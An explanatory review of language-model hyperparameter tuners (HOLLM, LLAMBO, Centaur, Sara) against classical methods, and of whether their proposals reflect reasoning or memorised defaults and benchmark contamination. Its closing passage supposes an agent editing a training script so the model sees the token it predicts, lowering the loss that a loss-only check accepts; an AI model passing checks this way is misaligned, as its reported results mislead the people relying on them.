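Language models are poor at spreading guesses evenly. In *Improving LLM-based Global Optimization with Search Space Partitioning*, Schwanke, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 for 80 random points in a square, and the points clustered in some places and left others empty. When they divided the square into 16 parts and asked for five points in each, the points covered it much more evenly. Their tuner, HOLLM, builds on this observation.

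At the start of each round, the program divides the search space into boxes from scratch. It splits the space in two along the hyperparameter whose past values vary most, then splits each half the same way, until every box holds only a few trials. With nine hyperparameters, the limit is five trials per box.

It then scores each box with a bandit rule. The name comes from the problem of dividing a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player has to balance the best machine so far against machines that have had little testing. HOLLM's score is

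B = M + α × (β₁V + β₂E).

M reflects the best result found in the box, V reflects the box's size, and E reflects how uncertain its results are. Each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the boxes. The weights β₁ and β₂ add to 1. E grows when results in a box vary widely, but it is zero for any box that has at least the average number of trials. The factor α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the search, so the program explores at first and later concentrates on the boxes with the best results.

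Suppose a small, well-tested box contains the best result so far and has M = 1, V = 0 and E = 0.2, while a large, little-tested box has M = 0.3, V = 1 and E = 1. With equal weights, their scores are 1.1 and 1.3 at the start and about 1.00 and 0.31 by the end. The program picks boxes at random in proportion to their scores, so the large box is slightly more likely to be picked at the start but less than a third as likely as the small one by the end.

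HOLLM picks five boxes per round. For each box, the language model receives the full trial history and the box's limits, proposes five configurations, and predicts their results. HOLLM then runs the four configurations with the best predictions out of the 25.

Schwanke and colleagues ran most of their tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with ten runs of 50 trials per method. On mathematical test functions and engineering problems such as car crash safety, HOLLM usually matched or beat both classical tuners and the same language model without boxes, and it had the best average rank overall. It also kept a clear lead on the crash-safety problem when the researchers added random noise to the results, which is encouraging for tuning training runs.

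But the boxes made little difference for hyperparameters. The test involved tuning nine settings of a small neural network, each with two to six permitted values, on four datasets. HOLLM and the language model without boxes both beat strong classical tuners by similar amounts. Schwanke and colleagues suggest that dividing the space helps less when settings can take only a few values. Drawing random configurations from the same boxes did much worse, so most of the benefit on this task came from the language model's proposals.

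In preliminary tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash, HOLLM found the exact minimum of a 20-variable Ackley function within 50 trials, while classical methods made little progress. That minimum lies where every variable is zero, in the middle of the permitted range. GPT-4 missed Ackley's minimum when Zhang and colleagues shifted it, so HOLLM's success may partly reflect a guess that the answer is zero.

HOLLM worked better with weak language models than LLAMBO did. On the crash-safety problem, Llama 3.1 8B stopped improving immediately when it searched the whole space, but came close to Gemini's performance inside HOLLM. On the neural-network settings, the benefit varied among open models. A 2026 follow-up by the same group extends the method to problems with several goals.

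### What each design costs

The designs differ greatly in how much they use the language model.

| Design | What the language model does | Language-model use | Source of uncertainty estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting trials only | Proposes the first few configurations | One request per search | The classical tuner |
| SLLMBO | Proposes about half the trials | One request every two trials, on average | None for its own proposals |
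| HOLLM | Proposes and ranks configurations within boxes | About ten requests per four trials | Spread of real results in each box |
| LLAMBO | Proposes candidates and predicts their results | 220 responses per trial | Spread of repeated predictions |

For each trial, LLAMBO generates 20 candidates and ten predictions per candidate, or 220 responses in total. A 25-trial search therefore takes about 5,500 responses, and the prompts get longer as the history grows. By comparison, a 50-trial HOLLM search cost about $0.14 and took five and a half minutes. Even LLAMBO's overhead may be small compared with the cost of long training runs, but the language model becomes the main expense when trials take seconds.

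LLAMBO uses 220 language-model responses per trial, and 200 of them go to the surrogate, the part that did worst in the reproduction. The language model could instead propose only the starting points and candidates, and a Gaussian process or random forest could choose among the candidates. This would cut the responses to 20 per trial and improve the uncertainty estimates. It would be easy to build because LLAMBO's parts are separable, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Rychert and colleagues report a full search with this combination.

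Schwanke and colleagues offer some evidence for keeping the language model as surrogate. They replaced HOLLM's predictions with those of a Gaussian process on three engineering problems, and the language model ranked configurations more accurately on all three. However, on two of the problems the Gaussian process's errors were far larger than those from always predicting the average. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a well-fitted Gaussian process would perform.

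HOLLM also relies less on its surrogate than LLAMBO does. It uses the language model's predictions only to rank candidates, and chooses where to explore based on the sizes of the boxes and the real results in them. An overconfident language model can still waste trials by ranking candidates badly, but it can't stop the program from visiting neglected regions. The drawback is that the tuner itself has new hyperparameters, such as the number of boxes to pick and the starting value of α. Schwanke and colleagues found that the best starting value of α varied by dataset.

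## Given the same budget, do language models tune better than classical algorithms?

Most comparisons between language models and classical tuners stop after 10 to 50 trials, which favours the tuner with the better first guess. In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues published a much longer comparison, with about 300 trials or more per search, on the training script from Karpathy's autoresearch. The classical tuners clearly beat a mid-sized open language model that had to choose values for a fixed list of hyperparameters. Stronger models have since matched the classical tuners on that script, and they outperform them on some other tasks.

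### Nine tuners on one training script

Karpathy's agent had cut the script's loss to about 0.978 in under 100 trials. In a later experiment by Ziv, TPE beat the agent on a similar budget, but an expert had picked the hyperparameters it tuned. To avoid relying on that expertise, Ferreira and colleagues used the 14 hyperparameters their program had collected from the script, although they still set the ranges by hand.

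These losses are in bits per byte of text (usually abbreviated val_bpb), so models with different vocabularies can be compared. Lower values are better.

Four of the nine tuners were classical: TPE, CMA-ES, random search and SMAC. Two were versions of LLAMBO, one from OptunaHub and one that the researchers wrote based on the LLAMBO paper. A fixed-space agent read the trial history and proposed values for the 14 hyperparameters, while a code-editing agent could rewrite anything in the training script. The ninth tuner, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

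Each search had the same budget of 24 hours of training time on one H200 GPU, split into five-minute trials. The language model's response time did not count toward it. Trials that ran out of GPU memory crashed within 30 seconds, and the tuner received a loss of 100 for them, far worse than any real result. Every search began from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991, and each tuner ran three times with different random seeds. The language model was usually Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, with its step-by-step thinking mode turned off.

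This table shows the best val_bpb each tuner found, averaged over its runs, with the standard deviation across seeds where available. Centaur's results come later.

| Tuner | Best val_bpb | Trials that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
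| LLAMBO, rewritten from the paper | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, OptunaHub version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Fixed-space agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The fixed-space agent did worst. In almost 290 trials it improved on the default settings by less than 0.001, while TPE improved on them by 0.014.

Three runs per tuner are enough to establish the big gaps but not the small ones. A rough check is to divide each gap by its standard error, which estimates how much the gap would vary across repeats of the whole experiment. TPE leads the fixed-space agent by about 12 standard errors and the rewritten LLAMBO by between three and four. It leads the code-editing agent with Qwen by only 1.6 and CMA-ES by 0.7, so luck could account for either lead.

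The results therefore show that TPE beat Qwen when both had to work within the fixed list, but they don't establish an order among TPE, SMAC, CMA-ES and the code-editing agent. With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent finished only 0.0002 behind TPE, about a tenth of TPE's standard deviation. Ferreira and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that editing code "narrows the gap but does not close it", even with Opus. There is better evidence that the classical tuners are faster, since they reached similar results about four times faster than the code-editing agent with Qwen.

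### Do crashes explain the difference?

Ferreira and colleagues argue that small and mid-sized language models lose track of what earlier trials showed, especially which configurations crash. TPE and CMA-ES keep a numerical summary of past results, and each crash shifts that summary away from the settings that caused it. A language model has to infer this from a list of trials in its prompt. The main evidence is that TPE crashed in only 11% of trials, while the two versions of LLAMBO crashed in 48% and 61%, close to the 56% for random search.

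The 61% is weak evidence because the OptunaHub version hides failed trials from LLAMBO's surrogate, so the language model could hardly learn from them. The rewritten version's 48% is slightly better than random search, but the penalty of 100 may have affected that result. LLAMBO calculates its target score from the best and worst results so far. With its usual setting, a best result of 0.98 and a worst of 100 would give a target of almost 11, so LLAMBO would look for settings that produce a terrible model. If the rewritten version included crashes in that calculation, the formula caused some of its failures, not the language model.

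The fixed-space agent is a bigger problem for the diagnosis. It used the same Qwen model and crashed in only 1% of trials, but it avoided crashes by exploring little beyond its starting point. On a grid that divides each numerical hyperparameter's range into five equal parts, the agent's successful trials fell into 29 cells, and TPE's fell into 518.

Crashes also use little of the budget because they end quickly. Multiplying each tuner's number of trials by its success rate gives the number of models it actually trained.

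| Tuner | Trials per search | Crashed | Completed trials, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 317 | 11% | 282 |
| SMAC | 431 | 36% | 276 |
| LLAMBO, rewritten | 496 | 48% | 258 |
| Random search | 568 | 56% | 250 |

Random search completed only about 11% fewer trials than TPE, far too small a difference to explain random search's result. SMAC crashed more than twice as often as CMA-ES and did at least as well. A high crash rate therefore looks more like a sign that a tuner isn't learning from its results than the reason it does badly. The paper's claim that avoiding crashes matters more than exploring widely doesn't fit the fixed-space agent, which crashed least often of all the tuners but came last.

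Stronger models crash less when they edit code. On their project page, Ferreira and colleagues report failure rates of 19% for Qwen 0.8B, 12% for Qwen 27B, 5% for Opus 4.6 and 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But Gemini finished at 0.9826, no better than Qwen 27B.

Independent work supports the broader idea that some language models make poor use of results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu had open models choose experiments in genetics and chemistry, then replaced the true outcomes with randomly shuffled ones. The models did just as well with the shuffled outcomes, so the feedback was not helping them. This isn't true of every model and task, because Qwen3-32B's score fell by two-thirds when Huai and colleagues hid its earlier results.

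### Centaur

Centaur pairs a language model's knowledge of neural networks with the record of past results that CMA-ES keeps. Each trial goes as follows.

1. CMA-ES draws a configuration from its normal distribution, as usual.
2. On a random 30% of trials, a program puts this configuration into a prompt for the language model, along with the state of CMA-ES: the centre of its distribution, the step size and the covariance matrix. The prompt also lists the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It advises the model to stay near the centre when the step size is small, and to rely on its knowledge of transformers when the step size is large.
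3. The language model returns a configuration, which the program uses instead. The model may keep the one from CMA-ES, but Qwen 27B never did, and the 0.8B version did so only 5% of the time.
4. The program trains the target model and gives the result to CMA-ES, even if the language model chose the configuration. The language model's choices therefore shift the distribution that CMA-ES draws from next.

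Ferreira and colleagues illustrate this with trial 136 of one run, where the language model changed four settings.

| Setting | CMA-ES | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Every layer attends to all the text | Every layer attends only to nearby text |
| Device batch size | 61 | 64 |
| Total batch size, in tokens | 133,143 | 131,072 |
| One of the four learning rates | 0.208 | 0.3 |

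The result was 0.9837, the best in that run up to then. The changes make sense, because attending only to nearby text saves memory and GPUs handle batch sizes that are powers of two more efficiently. But nobody trained the configuration that CMA-ES had proposed, so it might have done just as well. Because four things changed at once, it is also impossible to say which change helped.

Over the whole run, the language model chose 88 of the 275 trials, and six of them (about 7%) set a new best result. CMA-ES chose the other 187, and 18 of them (about 10%) did. Ferreira and colleagues take the language model's six as evidence that it contributes something beyond CMA-ES, but its success rate was lower. If it helped, it probably did so indirectly, by giving CMA-ES useful results from parts of the search space that CMA-ES would not have tried.

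Centaur averaged 0.9763 with Qwen 27B, 0.9766 with Qwen 0.8B and 0.9767 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These are all better than the 0.9785 from CMA-ES alone, but practically the same as TPE's 0.9768. Centaur was also more consistent than CMA-ES, whose three runs ranged from 0.9741, better than any of these averages, to 0.9829. Centaur's standard deviation with Qwen 27B was 0.0005. With Opus 4.6, Centaur's average improved to 0.9739 ± 0.0012, about two standard errors ahead of TPE. Fewer crashes don't explain the improvement, since 17% of trials failed with Opus, compared with 15% with Qwen 27B.

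The researchers also varied how many trials went to the language model. Each average below comes from two runs, except those at 30%, which come from three.

| Share of trials given to the language model | Qwen 0.8B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% (default) | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

At 80%, the version with Qwen 27B scored 0.9902, almost the same as Qwen 27B's score as a fixed-space agent and worse than random search. CMA-ES updates its distribution from whatever trials it receives, so if most of them come from a model that stays close to the default settings, the distribution may end up there too.

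The results show no clear trend for ratios from 10% to 50%. All eight averages in that range beat CMA-ES alone, which suggests that a little help from the language model is useful. But all eight are compared with the same three CMA-ES runs, one of which went badly. Choosing the best ratio after seeing these results would give Centaur an unfair advantage, though the default of 30% isn't the best value in either column.

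The ranking of the ratios is fragile. Ferreira and colleagues posted five versions of the paper between 25 March and 17 April 2026. In an earlier version, Qwen 0.8B did best at a ratio of 20%, with a result of 0.9735. In the April version, the result for that ratio is 0.9748, and 10% does best.

### More seeds and stronger models

The study covers one small model trained for five minutes per run. The language models had no tools, so they couldn't look up documentation or papers. Qwen's thinking mode was off, and its replies were limited to 2,048 tokens when it worked within the fixed list, or 16,384 when it edited code. Newer language models have overtaken all the ones in the paper. Ferreira and colleagues have tried to address some of these limits by adding seeds and newer Claude models to a live tracker, and its results to May 2026 differ considerably from the paper's.

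TPE averages 0.9755 over eight runs, compared with 0.9768 in the paper. CMA-ES is at 0.9774. The Claude averages below come from five runs each, except Centaur with Opus 4.6, which has eight. The Qwen figures are from the paper.

| Language model | Fixed-space agent | Code-editing agent | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.9814 | 0.9763 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9764 | 0.9800 | 0.9780 |
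| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9757 | 0.9753 | 0.9738 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9752 | 0.9790 | 0.9764 |

The fixed-space agent improved most. With Qwen it did worse than random search, but with either version of Opus it is level with TPE, even though the Claude models also ran without thinking. The paper had concluded that limiting language models to a fixed list of hyperparameters fails to use their strengths, but that conclusion now looks specific to Qwen. The Opus results are also evidence against a general claim that language models can't keep track of a few hundred trials.

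Centaur with Opus 4.6 still has the best average, but the evidence that it beats TPE is borderline. If the two were equally good, a lead this consistent would appear about 5.5% of the time (one-sided p = 0.055). The tracker compares nine combinations of tuner and Claude model with TPE. If those comparisons were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result this good by luck. Centaur with Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than TPE, so any advantage may depend on the model.

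### Results on other tasks

Later studies test newer models on other problems. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent and several classical tuners the same starting results and the same number of trials. The agent was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running in Codex, a coding harness that let it write and run Python between trials. It scored 0.554 on hyperparameter tasks from Bayesmark. The same model scored 0.519 when it answered directly from the prompt, without tools. The best classical tuner, a Gaussian process, scored 0.432. TuRBO, a Bayesian optimization method that concentrates on a promising region and resizes it as it goes, scored 0.387, while CMA-ES scored 0.361 and TPE scored 0.344.

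Their score favors early progress, because the final result counts for only 30% and the average of the best result so far, taken over the whole search, counts for 70%. Suppose two tuners both finish with a quality of 0.8, but one gets there on the first trial and the other climbs steadily from zero. The first scores 0.8 and the second about 0.52. This scoring is reasonable for a search that might have to stop at any time, but part of the agent's lead may come from the familiar head start.

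Chen and colleagues also ran seven models on one task from each of five fields, with a Gaussian process for comparison. These are the scores on the hyperparameter task.

| Tuner | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.617 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.616 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.600 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.596 |
| Gaussian process | 0.585 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.572 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.526 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.509 |

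Four of the seven models beat the Gaussian process, all by small margins on a single task. Only GPT-6 Astra beat it in all five fields, which also included database settings, chip layout and molecule design. A better classical tuner might have changed that result. On a wider set of database tasks, the classical tuner TuRBO scored 0.660, well ahead of the DeepSeek agent's 0.525.

There is also one comparison on language-model training, the kind of task autoresearch involves. Stern and colleagues gave LLMTuna and TPE the same search space and starting configuration. LLMTuna reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE reached 0.9808 on its 22nd and did not improve in the remaining eight. The result is encouraging for language models but far from conclusive, because it comes from a single configuration of the experiment.

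The main recent result in the other direction comes from Rodrigues and colleagues, who found classical search ahead of Claude Haiku after 40 trials on small tabular datasets. But the choice of tuner made little difference on most of the eight datasets, and one dataset accounts for nearly all of the lead in test accuracy. TPE was 1.2 percentage points ahead across all eight but only 0.2 points ahead without that one, a gap that could be chance.

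### Who should be in charge?

Centaur gives the classical tuner control and lets the language model intervene. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) instead give a language-model agent, Sara, control of a Bayesian optimization program. Sara can request the surrogate's predictions, accept or reject its proposals, narrow the ranges, and change the acquisition function during the search. They argue that putting an optimizer's state into a prompt, as Centaur does, makes too little use of an agent's ability to plan over many steps, and they report that Sara does substantially better than Centaur. Without prior knowledge of the problem, Sara only matches the best Bayesian optimization, but it outperforms it when the instructions contain useful information about the task.

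Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea and found no overall benefit. With only Python, their agent averaged 0.589 on eight tasks. It averaged 0.574 with an added tool that suggests configurations from a Gaussian process, and 0.538 with a fuller set of tools based on Sara's. The effect varied by task. The agent often ignored the new tools and wrote its own analysis. On one chip-layout task, for example, it fitted a simple model to the earlier layouts and used it to design better ones.

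A surrogate may be more useful when the agent edits code, where there are too many possible changes to list. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose versions of the autoresearch script while a surrogate estimated how well each would do and how uncertain that estimate was. This reduced val_bpb about 2.4 times as much as a language model did working alone from the same starting point. Their agent could change the program, so this result can't be compared directly with the scores from tuning the 14 hyperparameters.

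The simplest way to combine an agent with a classical tuner may be to switch from one to the other partway through a search. When Chen and colleagues used the agent for the first part and TuRBO for the rest, the average score was 0.570. The agent alone scored 0.569, and TuRBO alone scored 0.475. Given a good start, the classical tuner did as well as the agent without any further language-model calls.

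## Do the suggestions come from reasoning about the task or from remembered defaults?

A language model that proposes a learning rate of 0.001 may have inferred that this rate suits the task, or it may be repeating a number that appears in thousands of published scripts. If the task changes so that a different rate would work better, a model that is repeating the number is less likely to adjust its proposal.

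A model that recalls defaults proposes values that are common in published code, whatever the task. Its proposals stay roughly the same when the prompt contains a different dataset or different past results. If the model is reasoning about the task, such changes shift its proposals towards configurations that do better on the new task. The direction of the shift matters because almost any change to a prompt alters the numbers a little.

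A good first guess could come from either reasoning or memory, because default values became standard by working well on ordinary tasks, and most tuning benchmarks consist of such tasks. Rodrigues and colleagues used one fixed default for all eight of their tabular datasets, a random forest of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 16. Claude Haiku's first proposal improved on the default's cross-validation accuracy by only 0.22 percentage points, so a model that repeated the default from memory would have scored almost as well.

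### A task with an unusual learning rate

Brunzema and colleagues built a synthetic tuning task that calculates a loss from a formula instead of training a network. They used it to test how their agent, Sara, handles a change of goal, but the same formula can separate recall from reasoning. For a target model with 10 million parameters, the best learning rate is 0.01. Leaving out random noise, any other rate η adds this much to the loss:

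0.6 × (log₁₀ η − log₁₀ 0.01)²

| Learning rate | Added loss |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 (a customary choice with Adam) | 0.60 |
| 0.003 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.14 |

The task description doesn't reveal the best learning rate, so 0.001 is a reasonable first proposal whether the tuner is reasoning or recalling a default. Suppose the next two trials use 0.0003 and 0.003, and the loss is lower at each higher rate. A tuner that relies on recall will keep proposing values near 0.001, while one that uses the results will try something above 0.003. The second tuner could also fit a parabola to the three results on a logarithmic scale, which would put the minimum at exactly 0.01.

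But fitting a parabola takes no knowledge of neural networks. Reasoning about the task therefore involves two abilities: adjusting suggestions to the task description before any trial, and adjusting them to results afterwards. A model may have only one of these.

The usual values work badly on vehicle, one of Rodrigues and colleagues' datasets, where Claude Haiku stayed near the default and fell behind random search. Four of the other six language models did the same, including GPT-5-chat, even though the prompts included their earlier results. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max moved away from the default, so not all language models get stuck this way. But this is a single dataset, and the choice of model made no clear difference on the other seven.

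### Hiding names and descriptions

If proposals depend on the task, hiding the task should make them worse. LLAMBO's predictions did get worse without the task description and hyperparameter names, both in the original tests and in the reproduction. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports a more extreme result for a method in which a language model supplies knowledge about the problem to a Bayesian optimizer that combines quick, rough evaluations with slower, more accurate ones. When the researchers anonymized the problem, all four language models declined to answer any of the 96 queries, and the search became identical to one without a language model. Across 16 combinations of model and supplied knowledge, the knowledge explained 92.8% of the variation in performance, and the choice of model explained 1.9%.

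These results show that language models use the text, but the models could be using it to recall defaults. A model needs the name "learning rate" to retrieve the usual learning rate, so hiding the name prevents recall as well as reasoning.

A more informative test keeps the hyperparameters' names and hides only the dataset. Zhang and colleagues' generic tuning prompts, for example, still beat random search. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) had Qwen3.5-397B predict the results of XGBoost configurations on California house prices without naming the dataset. Searches that used these predictions made the fastest early progress, although the classical tuner SMAC3 finished ahead. Brunzema and colleagues found a similar early lead on neural-network tuning tasks when the prompt described the network but did not identify the dataset. Much of the early lead therefore doesn't depend on knowing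 the particular dataset, as we would expect if the models are recalling defaults.

Some evidence suggests that models do adapt their suggestions to the task. LLAMBO's starting suggestions improved when the prompt described the dataset. Liu and colleagues also found that the correlations between suggested hyperparameters differed from task to task, which they interpreted as the model adjusting its suggestions. The improvement is stronger evidence, because correlations can change without the suggestions becoming more suitable. Zhang and colleagues inferred from GPT-4 Turbo's good results over 30 trials that it could choose settings for the specific problem. That is plausible, but a good score after 30 trials could be due to either the description or the feedback.

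The clearest example of a task description moving proposals in the right direction comes from chemistry. Brunzema and colleagues simulated four reactions that have the same six settings and permitted ranges but very different optima.

| Reaction | Best temperature | Best pH | Best share of water in the solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki–Miyaura | 70 °C | 9.5 | 45% |
| Mizoroki–Heck | 120 °C | 9.0 | 10% |
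| Buchwald–Hartwig | 100 °C | 11.5 | 3% |
| Grignard | 5 °C | 8.0 | 0% |

No single default suits all four reactions. The prompt named the reaction and described its chemistry but did not list good values. With this description, Sara quickly found the right region for each reaction. Its median final yield was 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points below the maximum, compared with 1.3 to 7.4 points for Ax, a standard Bayesian optimizer. Without the description, Sara converged at about the same rate as Ax.

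This is good evidence that Sara doesn't recall the same settings regardless of the task. But Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Sara, may have remembered a recipe for each of the four reactions. The researchers designed the simulated optima to reflect each reaction's known requirements, so a remembered recipe would do well. Distinguishing recall from reasoning requires a task whose best settings differ from anything the model could have read.

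### Changing the evidence

Gupta and colleagues left the description unchanged but shuffled the outcomes of experiments, and the language models did just as well. In a separate test, they used a method in which a language model picks promising areas and a program samples nearby candidates. When they replaced the model's picks with random ones, performance fell by more than half in some cases. The set-ups differed, but together the results suggest that the models contributed useful prior knowledge and made little use of feedback.

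Lei and Cooper gave several language models a few points from a curve and asked them to predict the rest. For the same points, naming the correct type of function improved the predictions, while naming the wrong type made them worse. Language models may also give no warning when their knowledge doesn't fit the task. Brunzema and colleagues cite Kristiadi and colleagues' *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery* (2024) as evidence that the models' uncertainty estimates can be unreliable in the search for molecules.

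### Moving the optimum

A shifted-optimum test keeps a problem's general shape but moves its optimum. Lei and Cooper ran this test on GPT-4o using Branin, a standard two-variable test function, and told the model only that the function was unknown. On the usual version, the best GPT-4o searches beat a Gaussian process. They then moved the optima and chose starting points whose values resembled those of the original function. GPT-4o's advantage disappeared, as one would expect if it had come from familiarity with Branin.

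*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (2025) found that the language model systematically suggested starting at the edges, the centre or the origin. This works well on some standard test functions, such as Ackley, whose minimum is at the origin, but good results on those functions are little evidence of how well the model tunes hyperparameters.

Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, ran a more thorough version with three Claude models. They repeated each 120-evaluation search five times. They disguised five standard functions by reordering the variables, reversing some of them, stretching each axis unevenly, and rescaling the output. This table shows the average gap to the best possible value on two of the functions.

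| Tuner | Ackley, plain | Ackley, disguised | Hartmann-6, plain | Hartmann-6, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 3.41 | 3.48 | 0.054 | 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 4.81 | 0.002 | 0.353 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 6.42 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.000002 | 0.024 |

All three Claude models found Ackley's exact optimum in every plain run, but none did so reliably when the function was disguised. The Gaussian process did about equally well on both versions, so the disguise had not simply made the function harder. The models' reasoning also shows recall. On the plain functions, the gap to the optimum typically shrank by several orders of magnitude around when a model named the function. It shrank more slowly on the disguised functions.

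Even so, Opus 5 did better than the Gaussian process on all five disguised functions when it chose one point at a time, which memory can't fully explain. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 did worse than it on four of the five, so the ability to search without a remembered answer seems to be recent.

The result also depends on what the model is shown. These scores come from searches in which each model kept one continuous conversation, including its earlier reasoning. When Opus 5 received only the list of past trials at each step, as in many hyperparameter experiments, its gap on disguised Ackley was 16.0, compared with 18.6 for random search.

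### Recognition despite the disguise

An agent can sometimes recognize a test function even after its optimum has been moved. Brunzema and colleagues renamed the variables, rescaled their ranges, and shifted each optimum by up to a quarter of the range. They then ran a version of Sara that could write and run code but could not use the Bayesian optimizer's predictions or proposals. It still identified Ackley in ten of ten runs and the six-variable Hartmann function in four of ten. The shift prevented it from going directly to the optimum, but knowing the function's shape made the rest of the search much faster.

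*HapBO* (2026) tested directly for this kind of memory by asking a language model for its best guess at each function's optimum before any trials. The model recognized only the Ackley family when the prompt left out the functions' names, but it gave the correct optimum every time when the prompt included them. A model that fails to produce an answer may therefore still have it memorized.

Randomly generated functions avoid the problem because they can't have been in any model's training data. Brunzema and colleagues generated such functions with 4 to 16 variables. At every size, Sara did substantially better with the Bayesian optimizer than without it. Sara still adapted to results without the optimizer, for example by adjusting one variable at a time or fitting curves to nearby points. On another problem, it wrote its own Gaussian process in plain Python. This is reasoning from evidence,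 but it is general numerical search and doesn't depend on understanding what is being tuned.

Few equivalent tests exist for hyperparameters. Nobody seems to have published a shifted-optimum test on a training script, although it would be easy to build. A researcher could have the script secretly multiply the learning rate by ten, so that the best value to enter is a tenth of the usual one. A model recalling defaults would keep entering the usual value, while one reasoning from evidence would lower it after a few bad trials. Swapping the labels of two hyperparameters would show whether a model relies on names or results when they conflict.

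No tuning comparison seems to use datasets published after the language model's training cutoff, either. LLAMBO's private and synthetic datasets come closest, but its lead on them could still come from generic defaults.

### When the answer is a published record

When a training script has a public history, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent may remember specific improvements as well as common defaults. If it has already seen the next record, matching that speedup shows that it can reproduce known code, but not that it can find the improvement itself.

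METR distinguishes direct contamination, where the model has seen the speedrun's code, from indirect contamination, where it has read about the same ideas elsewhere. Starting from the latest record avoids direct contamination, because the next record doesn't exist yet. Indirect contamination is harder to rule out because so many speedrun ideas came from earlier work. By METR's classification, techniques imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun added another factor of 1.6. An agent could therefore know the ideas behind most of the 31-fold speedup without having seen the speedrun. The risk is smaller for recent records, since a third of those set after January 2025 are based on ideas invented in the speedrun. But an agent that starts from the latest record can't be compared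 with a later human record until someone sets one.

Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up the next record during a run, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. In Brunzema and colleagues' experiments, each run took place in a folder that contained only the task description, a randomly named token and a link to the program that scored each trial. Although no file identified the function, the agent recognized it as Ackley every time.

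Another precaution is to use only records published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. This keeps a human record for comparison. However, code and discussion may be public before a record becomes official, and developers may add newer material in later rounds of training. Usable records also run out, since a model trained on text up to mid-2026 could have seen every record set by March of that year. Using recent records works best when the model also has no internet access, because otherwise it could look up what it doesn't remember. Even with both precautions, the model can still apply an idea from an older paper.

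Applying an older idea isn't necessarily a flaw. Human contestants read papers too, and getting a known technique to work in a new script takes skill. One speedrun record came from adopting FlexAttention, then a newly released PyTorch feature. Contamination matters most when someone claims that an agent discovered something.

### When remembered defaults are enough

The source of a good suggestion may not matter to someone who just wants a well-tuned model. Remembered defaults can save trials, and a classical tuner lacks them. In Ferreira and colleagues' Centaur experiment, the language model chose power-of-two batch sizes, which are worth using even if the model was only repeating a convention.

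The same can be true in specialized fields. Hu and colleagues tested Opus 5 on 23 molecule-design tasks, allowing it 210 evaluations on each. It scored 0.596 on average, about the same as GenMol, a model trained specifically on drug-like molecules, which scored 0.590. ExLLM, which puts a language model inside a more elaborate search program, scored 0.738.

Remembered defaults help most when the task resembles published ones, each trial takes a lot of compute, and nobody has supplied a good starting point. The neural-operator experiments of Chan and Mora Jimenez meet these conditions. Remembered defaults add little if the script already contains sensible settings, as with the Qwen agent that stayed near its starting values on Karpathy's script. Rodrigues and colleagues instead recommend giving a classical tuner a good default, which costs nothing per proposal.

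Relying on defaults works poorly when the best settings are unusual, as they were on the vehicle dataset. A person tuning a new architecture or optimizer often can't know in advance whether they will be. One safeguard is to run a few trials far from the usual values and check whether the tuner's next proposals change in response to the results.

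## What changes when the agent edits the training script itself?

An agent that edits the training script can make changes beyond the settings a person listed for it to tune, such as fixing mistakes in the code.

A bad edit can stop the program from running, for example if one part of the network now outputs 512 numbers but the next part needs 768. Other edits run but don't do what the agent intended. If such an edit harms learning, the harm will be visible in the validation loss. But if it accidentally gives the model access to the token it is supposed to predict, the loss falls, and a loop that checks only the loss will keep the mistake.

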